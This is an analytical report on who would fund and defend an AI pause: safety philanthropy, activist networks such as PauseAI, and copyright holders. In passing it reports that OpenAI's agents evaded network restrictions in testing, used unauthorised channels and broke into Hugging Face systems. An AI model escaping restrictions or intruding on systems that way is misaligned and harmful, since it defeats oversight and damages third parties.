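Election spending is a small part of the money behind AI safety. Philanthropic funders expect to give the field about $1.85 billion in 2026, nearly thirty times what Public First says it spent on the midterms. More than half of that comes from one organisation, and its largest recent grants pay for research, which does not depend on a pause. The richest funders could afford to defend a pause for years, even if the pause wiped out much of the AI companies' value. But few of them have asked for one, and a pause would remove the urgency behind much of their recent giving.

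### What the main funders support

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, global health and farm animal welfare. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

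Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It is also giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz became its second funder in 2026. That year's main round recommended $63 million in grants, $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. The total was more than double the top of the fund's own estimate. These figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking funding, compiled by the grant-making platform Manifund.

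Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, who provide most of the money for its AI safety grants. The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and works on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, campaigns as well as funding others. It made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025, and it also pays people who make online content about the dangers of AI.

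The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the newest of the large funders. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them.

### One donor's share

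Manifund lists how much 13 funders give. The entries for 2025 add up to $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72 per cent. The expected total for 2026 is $1.852 billion, of which Coefficient is expected to give $1 billion, or 54 per cent.

Much of the new money behind this apparently rapid diversification is only planned. Without the $250 million that Manifund estimates for the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The table's $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare. The 2025 column also has gaps, such as a blank for Astralis, which had begun making grants.

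The table counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants and has its own row. Leaving out BlueDot's $11 million would raise Coefficient's share by only 0.3 percentage points. Including Moskovitz's contributions to SFF and to a new fund called Lightcone Commons has a slightly larger effect, bringing the share that depends on Coefficient or on him personally to about 56 per cent.

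Sources also differ on what the $1 billion covers. Manifund's profile of Coefficient describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics. But in its September figures, Coefficient lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far this year, so the $1 billion appears to be for AI alone. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff likewise expected about $1 billion "in AI grantmaking" from Good Ventures. The broader description fits the 2025 figure better, because the $409 million includes an $85 million fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million would lower its 2025 share to 69 per cent.

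Government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding in about 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. But governments mostly fund research and testing institutes. They rarely pay campaigners to pressure them, so advocacy depends on private donors much more than research does.

### How much of the money supports a pause?

Almost none of the large funders has made a pause its goal. The figures and the summaries of each funder's priorities in the table below come from Manifund, but the public positions of the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient come from other sources.

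| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | Main use | Closest it comes to supporting a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1B | Research, security, training, policy | Says it wants to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | Resilience to biological and cyber threats, model safety | Nothing in its listed priorities |
| Longview | $200M | Grants recommended to wealthy donors | Nothing in its listed priorities |
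| Astralis | $100M | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia | International cooperation |
| SFF | $64M | Reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction | Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches |
| Future of Life Institute | $7M in grants (2025) | Outside research and advocacy, online content | Called for a six-month pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025 |

Among the big donors, Tallinn comes closest to supporting a pause. His list of ways to restrict AI includes speed limits on training, certification of data centres, liability laws, labelling and committees with a veto. Liability and labelling are guardrails, but a speed limit on training could amount to the cap that a pause requires. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, until scientists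 broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The ban could last for years, but it would allow some frontier training below that level.

Lightcone Commons may also be friendlier to a pause than most funders. It expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, and its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for an international halt. If all the grants from Lightcone Commons, SFF and the Future of Life Institute supported restriction, the total would be about $116 million, or 6 per cent of what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give. That is less than Coefficient's single grant to Resolution. The total certainly overstates these three funders' support for restriction, since they also pay for a good deal of research. But it leaves out the Future of Life Institute's own campaigns and any grants other funders make to supporters of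 a pause.

Money for guardrails is harder to separate from money for research. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but its published totals don't show how much goes to policy. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between rival AI companies. Coefficient wants to start projects on "agreement verification technology", which could help countries check that others are keeping an AI agreement. A pause that covered China and the United States would need this technology, so a funder that takes no position on a pause can make one easier to carry out.

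Donors also support people who call for a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, traced some of the organisational help behind the letter to Encode AI, an advocacy group that SFF and the Future of Life Institute fund. A few million dollars given to groups like this may do more for a pause than hundreds of millions spent on alignment research.

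Much of the rest could not easily move to a campaign against repeal. Good Ventures is a private foundation, and American law bars private foundations from election campaigns and taxes their lobbying so heavily that few attempt it. They can fund research, general education, and the running costs of charities that do a limited amount of lobbying. If Congress were about to vote on ending a pause, supporters of the pause would need lobbyists and adverts more than another research institute. Moskovitz and Tuna could pay for those with their own money, but that would be a personal decision, separate from Coefficient's budget.

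### What a pause would do to donors' fortunes

A pause would lower the value of frontier AI companies, and the donors behind most of this money have owned shares in them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, a $124 million round in 2021, and is an observer on its board. Anthropic's announcement of the round also listed Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) as investors. The funders connected with these investors, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about three-quarters of the giving projected for 2026 in Manifund's table. There is little public information about how much of their wealth is still in AI shares.

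Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away 5 per cent a year, or $500 million. If a pause cuts the value of the shares by 60 per cent, the AI half falls from $5 billion to $2 billion and the whole endowment falls to $7 billion. At the same payout rate, the foundation now gives $350 million a year, which is 30 per cent less. The percentage fall in giving is the fraction of the endowment in AI shares multiplied by the fall in their price, or 0.5 × 0.6. A foundation with only AI shares would give 60 per cent less.

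Expected future giving is even more exposed. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that new AI wealth could produce about $40 billion in donations a year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors would have to give away about a tenth of this each year to reach $40 billion. The projection covers every cause, from malaria to universities, and assumes that both listings go ahead.

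Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their market value. The dependence is worse for a pause, which is meant to stop the activity that investors are paying for. If a pause came before a company went public, employees might also struggle to sell their shares at a reasonable price.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made pledges, which are not legally binding, to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, these pledges were worth about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion in total. Other employees have pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match those gifts.

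Most of the money a founder would lose in a pause was meant for charity. A founder who has pledged $5.4 billion is worth about $6.75 billion, so a 60 per cent fall in that wealth would cost $4.05 billion, including $3.24 billion of the pledge. Personal greed may therefore be a weaker motive for opposing a pause than it first appears. But a founder who expects that $3.24 billion to save many thousands of lives also has an altruistic reason to oppose a pause, which may be easier to defend in public.

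The 30 per cent example also probably overstates the effect on the richest funders, who could keep their budgets unchanged if they chose to. The OpenAI Foundation owns an estimated quarter of the company, a stake worth some $220 billion when investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion. A 60 per cent fall would leave $88 billion. The foundation plans to commit a little over $1 billion across all its programmes in a year, about 1 per cent of that reduced wealth. The same fall would shrink the Anthropic founders' pledges to about $15 billion, eight times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

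Coefficient says its main constraint at present is staff time, not money. In its recruitment post, it warns that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A field that cannot spend everything its donors offer could lose a good part of that money before any organisation had to close. Smaller groups that depend on one fund's yearly grants would have less protection.

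Some funders deliberately limit their ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and no single donor dominates its funding, though its donors may hold AI shares like any other investor. It expects to raise about $100 million in 2026, roughly 5 per cent of the total in Manifund's table. Older foundations are also less financially exposed to AI companies, but most of their AI funding has aims other than safety. The Packard Foundation, for example, gave $2.3 million to Humanity AI, a five-year fund meant to give civil society more influence over how companies build and use AI.

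Coefficient announced its own safeguard in October 2026. When it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither has a financial interest in companies its policy work might affect. The investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The policy removes a conflict of interest from new investments, but if future donors fund Coefficient with money from Anthropic shares, a fall in Anthropic's share price will still reduce what they can give.

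### Do foundations stay with a cause?

A donor can stop funding a field even when it has the money to continue. The MacArthur Foundation did this in nuclear policy, where it was the largest private funder in the United States. In 2015 it made a large commitment to reducing the danger from material that can be used in nuclear weapons. A review it commissioned later found no clear path to that goal, and in 2021 the foundation said it would leave the field after about $30 million in final grants.

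By most estimates, MacArthur had supplied between a third and a half of philanthropic funding for nuclear policy. Other donors made up only part of the loss, and the field's philanthropic budget fell from about $50 million a year to about $30 million. Funding was shrinking when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the nuclear danger grew. Longview later set up a fund for nuclear weapons policy, which is still open, but organisations had already lost staff who would be hard to replace.

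AI safety depends on its largest funder at least as heavily. If a donor that provides 40 per cent of a field's money leaves, the others must give two-thirds more to make up the loss. If the donor provides 54 per cent, as Coefficient does on the 2026 figures, they must more than double their giving.

MacArthur left because progress was slow, but a pause could also lose donors once it became law. The charity now called March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after scientists developed a vaccine. Its original cause no longer needed it by then, whereas a pause would still need supporters after the law passed.

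Coefficient's own reasoning would give it a reason to spend less once a pause began. It says it is giving faster because powerful AI may arrive within the next few years. A successful pause would weaken that argument by delaying more capable models, and biosecurity or malaria might then seem more urgent. Tuna and Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, are also deliberately using it up. In remarks published by Stanford PACS (2026), the university's centre for philanthropy, Tuna says they are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which they would eventually exhaust their wealth, so what they spend in 2026 will not be available in the fifth year of a pause.

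Funding may last longer than this suggests. Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015, when the subject seemed strange to most other foundations, and it says most of its work is worth doing even if powerful AI takes a long time to arrive. A pause would also give alignment researchers more time to use its grants. Coefficient is also becoming less reliant on Moskovitz and Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025 across all causes, over twice the previous year's amount. But donors who value the extra time for research would not necessarily pay lobbyists to keep a pause in place.

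Some smaller AI safety funders have already closed or apparently dropped their plans. The Navigation Fund, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan seems never to have materialised. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, then only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Good Ventures also stopped funding several kinds of work in the mid-2020s, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now campaigns for a halt.

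Donors can also restrain the groups they keep funding. SFF says it will not recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, and in October 2026 it withdrew one researcher's grant over public statements it found objectionable. SFF has good reason to refuse money to people who encourage violence, but an activist group that needed angry supporters to defend a pause might find that its donors preferred to fund a quieter group.

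### Did donors manufacture the public's concern?

Opponents of AI regulation use this concentration of money to argue against the whole cause. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology writer who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction risk from AI. She calls the movement "top down" rather than grassroots, and traces much of its money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good.

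The total of $1 billion is plausible, but it is a poor measure of spending on public opinion. Weiss-Blatt's post, collected on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, started from two existing totals, $500 million and $883 million, and added $665 million to each for the Future of Life Institute. The $665 million was a single gift of cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. It makes up 57 per cent of her lower total and 43 per cent of the higher. The institute's outside grants in 2025 came to about 1 per cent of the gift, though it also spends on its own staff and campaigns.

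Coefficient's records allow a rough check that does not involve the gift. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* found that about $307 million of the first $2.6 billion Coefficient gave away went to AI safety. Adding its reported commitments for 2024 and 2025 brings the total to $826 million, which probably leaves out most of 2023. The wider field had therefore very likely received more than $1 billion when Sacks made his charge. But research has been the largest part of what Coefficient supports, and a grant for interpreting the inner workings of a language model would do little to frighten voters.

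Newer claims are much larger. A *New York Post* article reposted on Bubbles cites a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that says a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. The $37.8 billion matches the Anthropic founders' pledges, which are not reserved for AI safety. The $5.9 billion is well above the $3.5 billion that Manifund's database of AI safety funding has recorded from more than 800 funders since 2007. Coefficient has given about $7 billion to all causes, and the report's spending figure probably includes money for work unrelated to AI, such as global health.

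Sacks also pointed out that 83 per cent of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. The figure was 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands in what appears to be the same survey, by Ipsos. American donors spent far less on public debate in Canada and the Netherlands, so their money is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the United States and China.

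Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, not the extinction risks that worry the billionaires. If donors had manufactured the public's concern, it would probably resemble their own more closely. Adelstein also noted that a risk does not become less serious because rich people believe in it. A spokesperson for Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of a technology with enormous potential benefits.

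The Stanford Review makes a more specific accusation, that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown around three events in summer 2026: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the employees' letter and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. Some of its evidence is old friendships, former relationships and accounts on an online forum, which show little more than that people knew each other. It also says that Tallinn leads SFF, whereas Manifund describes him as SFF's funder, with a separate board and part-time evaluators who recommend the grants.

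Its evidence about publicity is better. Coxon announced his resignation from a social media account less than a week old, 18 minutes after the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him. Somebody had clearly planned the announcement, as people who resign in protest often do. The planning doesn't show that a donor paid for the announcement or that Coxon's warning was insincere. Donors also didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI chose Redwood as one of the two outside investigators, although Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November.

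It is more accurate to say that a few donors decide which public fears have professional advocates. Worry about AI would continue without Coefficient, but many of the people who turn it into reports, draft laws and testimony would need another employer. This dependence could become a serious weakness during a pause. Trumbull argues that diffuse interests win when they persuade lawmakers that their aims are legitimate, and companies seeking repeal would say that a few billionaires had bought the law. Supporters could answer more convincingly if some of their funding came from people whose livelihoods or neighbourhoods were at stake.

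## Would activist networks stay active once a pause began?

Activist networks such as PauseAI want the pause itself, so companies could not win them over with payments or a contract clause. Some of their organisers would probably still be working for it in its fifth year. But the networks are small and poor, and they grow fastest when people are frightened of AI, which should happen less often during a successful pause. A few hundred committed people could keep the movement going through several quiet years. Protecting the law would be much harder for them, because it takes lobbyists and people who can check what a regulator is doing, and the networks can pay for very few of either.

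### What the groups want and what they can afford

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, November 2026) compiles descriptions of the grassroots groups. The groups wrote most of the descriptions themselves, and nobody independently verified them. Gates argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area of AI safety. Gates founded one such group, which is a reason for some caution, but budgets published elsewhere support the claim.

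PauseAI, which has groups in 17 countries, asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty. It has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year, according to two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and the two recently split on bad terms, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. An appeal for donations, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, gives a projected 2026 budget of $440,000, apparently for PauseAI US. Together the two organisations would have about $640,000 a year, or 35 cents for every $1,000 that the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety.

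PauseAI says it has "thousands of supporters", and its British branch gives a better idea of what that means in practice. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the branch's director, Joseph Miller (2026), says all its staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year. He counts about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably turn up when asked. At three hours each, the 20 regulars supply 60 hours a month, a little over a third of a full-time job.

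Money is also short. PauseAI's central organisation could fund the British branch only until the end of June 2026, and da Rui and Fournes expected their own money to run out in October. PauseAI UK organised a march in November, so it evidently outlasted the June deadline. But a group with only a few months of funding can't promise that it will still exist in 2031.

The other groups differ in their demands as well as their methods. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, mainly briefs politicians and drafts policy. Da Rui and Fournes think PauseAI's role is to supply the voters who make it safe for politicians to act on such briefings. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Stop AI opposes superintelligence outright and prefers direct action. UnHerd's *Inside the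 AI resistance* (2026) describes a protest in which one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded.

Pull the Plug is less radical than its name suggests. It says on its *About Us* page that it is not "anti-AI" and wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies with binding powers over AI. An assembly might choose a pause, but it might equally choose rules about schools or copyright. The group started in January 2026 and has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, according to a *Guardian* report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. Its organisers say an anonymous donor in the AI industry backs it. A pause might well reduce that donor's income.

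Humans in Control, the American group Gates founded, also dates from January 2026. *Announcing Humans in Control* sets out two aims: to make AI safeguards matter in the 2028 election, and eventually to secure a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Guardrails could meet the first aim, but the second could require a pause.

Even PauseAI's commitment to a pause is conditional. Da Rui and Fournes call a pause "an instrument" and say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. This is sensible, but it gives companies a way to argue for ending the pause. In its fourth year, for example, they would say that alignment research had made training safe enough to resume, and PauseAI's members would have to judge whether that was true.

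### How bad news brings recruits

Two events in the summer of 2026 brought PauseAI far more volunteers than usual. In July, OpenAI's AI agents got around network restrictions during internal testing, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

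PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the first event and reached 681 in the week of the second, according to the same early October *Guardian* report. A Croatian news site also credits the figures to the newspaper (srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*). The *Guardian* presumably got them from PauseAI, whose chief executive, Maxime Fournes, it interviewed. If sign-ups were about 50 a week before July, the peak was nearly 14 times the normal rate.

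Signing up takes little effort, so turnout at marches is a stricter test of commitment. PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London on 28 February and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Pull the Plug, a co-organiser, estimated 500. Miller considers even 300 highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once. About half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, so closer to 150 may have come specifically to demand a pause, although he thinks that is a little low. The march ended in small-group discussions, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that organisers welcomed disagreement there.

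Yeni Şafak reports only that "hundreds" attended the November march, which PauseAI UK organised after the summer's surge. Miller had hoped that his next protest would be at least twice as large as February's. He had also said that attendance was doubling roughly every seven months, which would have meant about 730 people by November. "Hundreds" is consistent with both that figure and no growth. Support for a pause itself probably grew, since this march made a pause its central demand, but by far less than the fourteenfold rise in sign-ups.

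American turnout has been no better. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has promised to hold a march on Washington if 100,000 people pledge to attend. Marwell and Oliver found that each contributor must believe others will contribute, and the pledge is a clever way to address this, since nobody has to travel unless the crowd is certain to be large. But *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reported that only a little over 1,000 people had pledged, about 1 per cent of the target.

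Organising effort, as well as news, seems to affect turnout. A PauseAI UK protest in February 2025 was unusually small, and Miller blames himself for putting less work into it. He says attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising. If he is right, a paid organiser could partly make up for weaker recruitment in a quiet year.

### Would a pause remove the reason to join?

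PauseAI UK has built its strategy on expecting AI to keep getting more alarming. Miller thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As the technology improves, more people become worried, look for a group to join and find PauseAI. He calls AI progress and the companies behind it "our most effective marketing tool". A pause would stop most of that progress, and people who had only just become worried might stop worrying.

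A pause could also weaken the commitment of people who have already joined. Many have made sacrifices because they think there is very little time left. Miller suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run the British branch. Laiba Rehman, a student who appears in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. She put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. If a pause gave humanity another ten years, finishing the degree would seem much more worthwhile.

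Elliot Callender, who spent more than a month protesting in front of OpenAI, says in Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he now crosses the road in front of moving cars to save ten seconds, a risk he says would not be worth taking if he had a lot more time left. He also says that he will spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone. A pause would test whether that commitment is stronger than his sense of urgency. It might be, but a movement cannot assume that all its volunteers are as devoted as he is.

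Some alarming news would continue during a pause. Existing models, including those behind the Hugging Face break-in, would stay in use, and criminals would find new uses for them. Inspectors might also catch a company or a foreign government training a forbidden model, which would probably attract more new activists than any other event. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* predicts that further incidents will cause sudden jumps in public worry. But during a pause, the companies could cite the same incidents as evidence that the law was not making anyone safer.

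A network can also survive on much less recruitment than it had in September 2026. For illustration, a network that enters a pause with 1,000 active volunteers and recruits nobody will have 168 left after five years if 30 per cent leave each year, or 590 if 10 per cent leave. To stay at 1,000 with the higher rate of loss, it would need 300 new active volunteers a year, or about six a week. At 50 sign-ups a week, PauseAI's apparent rate before the Hugging Face break-in, one in nine would have to become active. At ten a week, more than half would have to, which is implausible. The network therefore needs to recruit a few people steadily and find some way of keeping them, but it can do without another Coxon.

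### How movements survive quiet years

The sociologist Verta Taylor studied how that can happen in *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), which covers the American women's movement between 1945 and the mid-1960s. She found that a small core had kept the movement going in those years, although many people assumed it had died after winning the vote in 1920. The core worked mainly through the National Woman's Party, which continued to campaign for an equal rights amendment to the Constitution. Taylor called this abeyance, a holding pattern in which a movement survives political hostility or indifference.

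Taylor identified several features that helped the party last. Its members cared intensely about the cause and had been committed to it for a long time, in some cases since the suffrage campaign. The party was exclusive, made up largely of educated, well-off white women who had time and money to give. Its centralised leadership let a small organisation keep working without constant debate. Its members also shared a culture of friendships and rituals, centred on a house in Washington that a rich supporter had helped the party to buy. The new wave of feminism in the 1960s inherited the older women's contacts and their main demand.

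PauseAI already has some of these features. Miller writes that social events strengthen the sense of community that keeps people involved for months and years, and PauseAI has brought together volunteers from around the world at conferences in London and Brussels. But it does not have a long history, a secure building or a generation of members who have worked together for decades, all of which the party had by 1945.

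A more serious problem with the comparison is that the National Woman's Party preserved a movement through the quiet years without winning its amendment or having to defend the vote, which nobody was seriously trying to repeal. Supporters of a pause would have to defend it from the first day against companies with a great deal to gain from ending it. A core like Taylor's could keep PauseAI alive for a decade and still fail to prevent the law's repeal in the third year. More encouragingly, the party's members lobbied for the ban on sex discrimination in employment that Congress added to the Civil Rights Act in 1964, which suggests that a few experienced people can matter a good deal when an opening appears.

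Research on individual activists helps to explain who stays. The sociologist Doug McAdam followed people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went had begun with similar beliefs to those who withdrew, but they belonged to more political organisations and had closer ties to other volunteers. About twenty years later, they remained more politically active than those who had withdrawn. James Downton and Paul Wehr interviewed peace activists in Colorado for *The Persistent Activist* (1997) and found that the persistent ones had arranged their jobs and family lives to leave room for activism. They also had a supportive community and ways of coping with exhaustion.

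This suggests that most of the 681 people who signed up in one week will not last, unless local groups quickly give them friends and something to do. They joined because of a news story, and many probably knew nobody in the movement. Miller says a large fraction of PauseAI UK's members had never been involved in grassroots advocacy. He considers this a strength, because it makes protests more interesting to journalists and the group more appealing to ordinary people. Given McAdam's evidence, it is also a reason to expect more of them to leave.

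The people who remain may not be the best advocates either, because a movement that loses its casual supporters keeps its most intense ones, some of whom may favour tactics that put everyone else off. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat from a man said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. The man arrested after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026 had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server.

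It would be unfair to blame PauseAI for one visitor to its server. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing people who want to destroy technology with those who want a pause. But companies seeking to repeal a pause would have good reason to encourage that confusion. Fournes thinks even non-violent disruption is "extremely counterproductive", because it lets AI companies present the whole movement as criminal. If he is right, a network of 200 people who patiently write letters would help a pause more than 2,000 people willing to block a road.

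### What a permanent presence would cost

If the pause were an American law, supporters could block its repeal with 41 senators, who might come from as few as 21 states. But they would also have to watch the agency that enforces it. Marches are a poor way to do this, because the agency could stop inspecting data centres without announcing it. Somebody would have to read its rules, compare its figures on chips with other sources, and complain when they don't match.

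A modest organisation for this purpose might have 15 paid staff:

- seven field organisers, each covering three states
- three people, including a lawyer, to monitor the agency
- two lobbyists in Congress
- a press officer
- a director and a fundraiser.

At $150,000 each, including travel and office costs, the 15 staff would cost $2.25 million a year, or $11.25 million over five years. These numbers are rough guesses, and a real organisation could easily need twice as many people. But current budgets fall far short even of this, since the two PauseAI organisations' combined $640,000 would pay for only four of the 15. The $440,000 budget alone would almost cover a lobbyist, a monitor and a field organiser, if the organisation did nothing else.

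Volunteers could do some of the field organisers' work. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes local organisers who train people to lobby and keep following up with their representatives, tedious work that a long pause would require. Volunteers would be less useful for monitoring, where one full-time specialist in chip supply could do more than a hundred part-time volunteers. They would also need a paid organiser to keep them coming back in a year when AI was hardly in the news.

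The estimate covers only the United States, but a treaty would also need defenders elsewhere. PauseAI's international network would be more valuable for this than its size in America suggests. Running a branch like the British one in all 17 countries would cost about £1.7 million a year, although Miller's 20 regular volunteers would be spread thinly across 650 parliamentary constituencies.

These are small sums by the standards of AI safety. Five years of the American organisation would cost less than a fifth of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round in 2026. The difficulty is finding funders who can legally pay for it. Private foundations mostly avoid funding lobbying, and nine of the 15 people would be either lobbyists or field organisers, who would also be lobbying whenever they asked people to write to a senator about repeal. Foundations could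 more easily fund the three monitors, since checking an agency's figures is research. The rest would need individual donors, who could give the whole $11.25 million as a reserve when the law passed, while they were still frightened enough to give it.

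## Do copyright holders want a pause or payment?

Copyright holders have the money and lawyers that activist networks lack, and many are already fighting AI companies in court. But nearly all want consent, payment and disclosure, which the companies could provide while training ever more capable models. No major holder appears to have asked for a halt to frontier training. A pause would cut some holders' licence income and might protect some from products that take their customers, but most would probably ignore it.

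### Large and small holders

Film studios, record labels, news publishers and image libraries each own thousands or millions of works. The three major record labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, are what Olson called a privileged group, because any one of them has enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit alone. A novelist may have three or four books in a training set of billions of works, and suing would cost far more than those books are likely to earn.

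American class actions partly solve this problem, because lawyers bring one case for everybody and take their fee from the winnings. In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. In 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training on books was fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, especially for a new purpose. But he ruled that Anthropic had broken the law by downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

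The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). An author who splits the award equally with a publisher gets about $1,500. The case's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, said the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November and cover about 70 per cent of each award. The rest depends on a final payment from Anthropic, so hundreds of thousands of claims still rely on the company being able to pay.

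The copyright holders' lawyers received $101.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). A fee of that size gives lawyers a reason to organise people with small claims. They cannot earn such a fee by winning a pause, because no court awards damages for a catastrophe that has not happened.

Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept the models it had trained and could still train new ones. The payment was less than half a per cent of the company's February valuation of $380 billion.

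### Where the large holders' cases stand

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its backer Microsoft in 2023 over the use of millions of its articles. Other publishers have joined the litigation, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On 1 September, the Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI, citing scientific progress and national security (The Straits Times, *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial.

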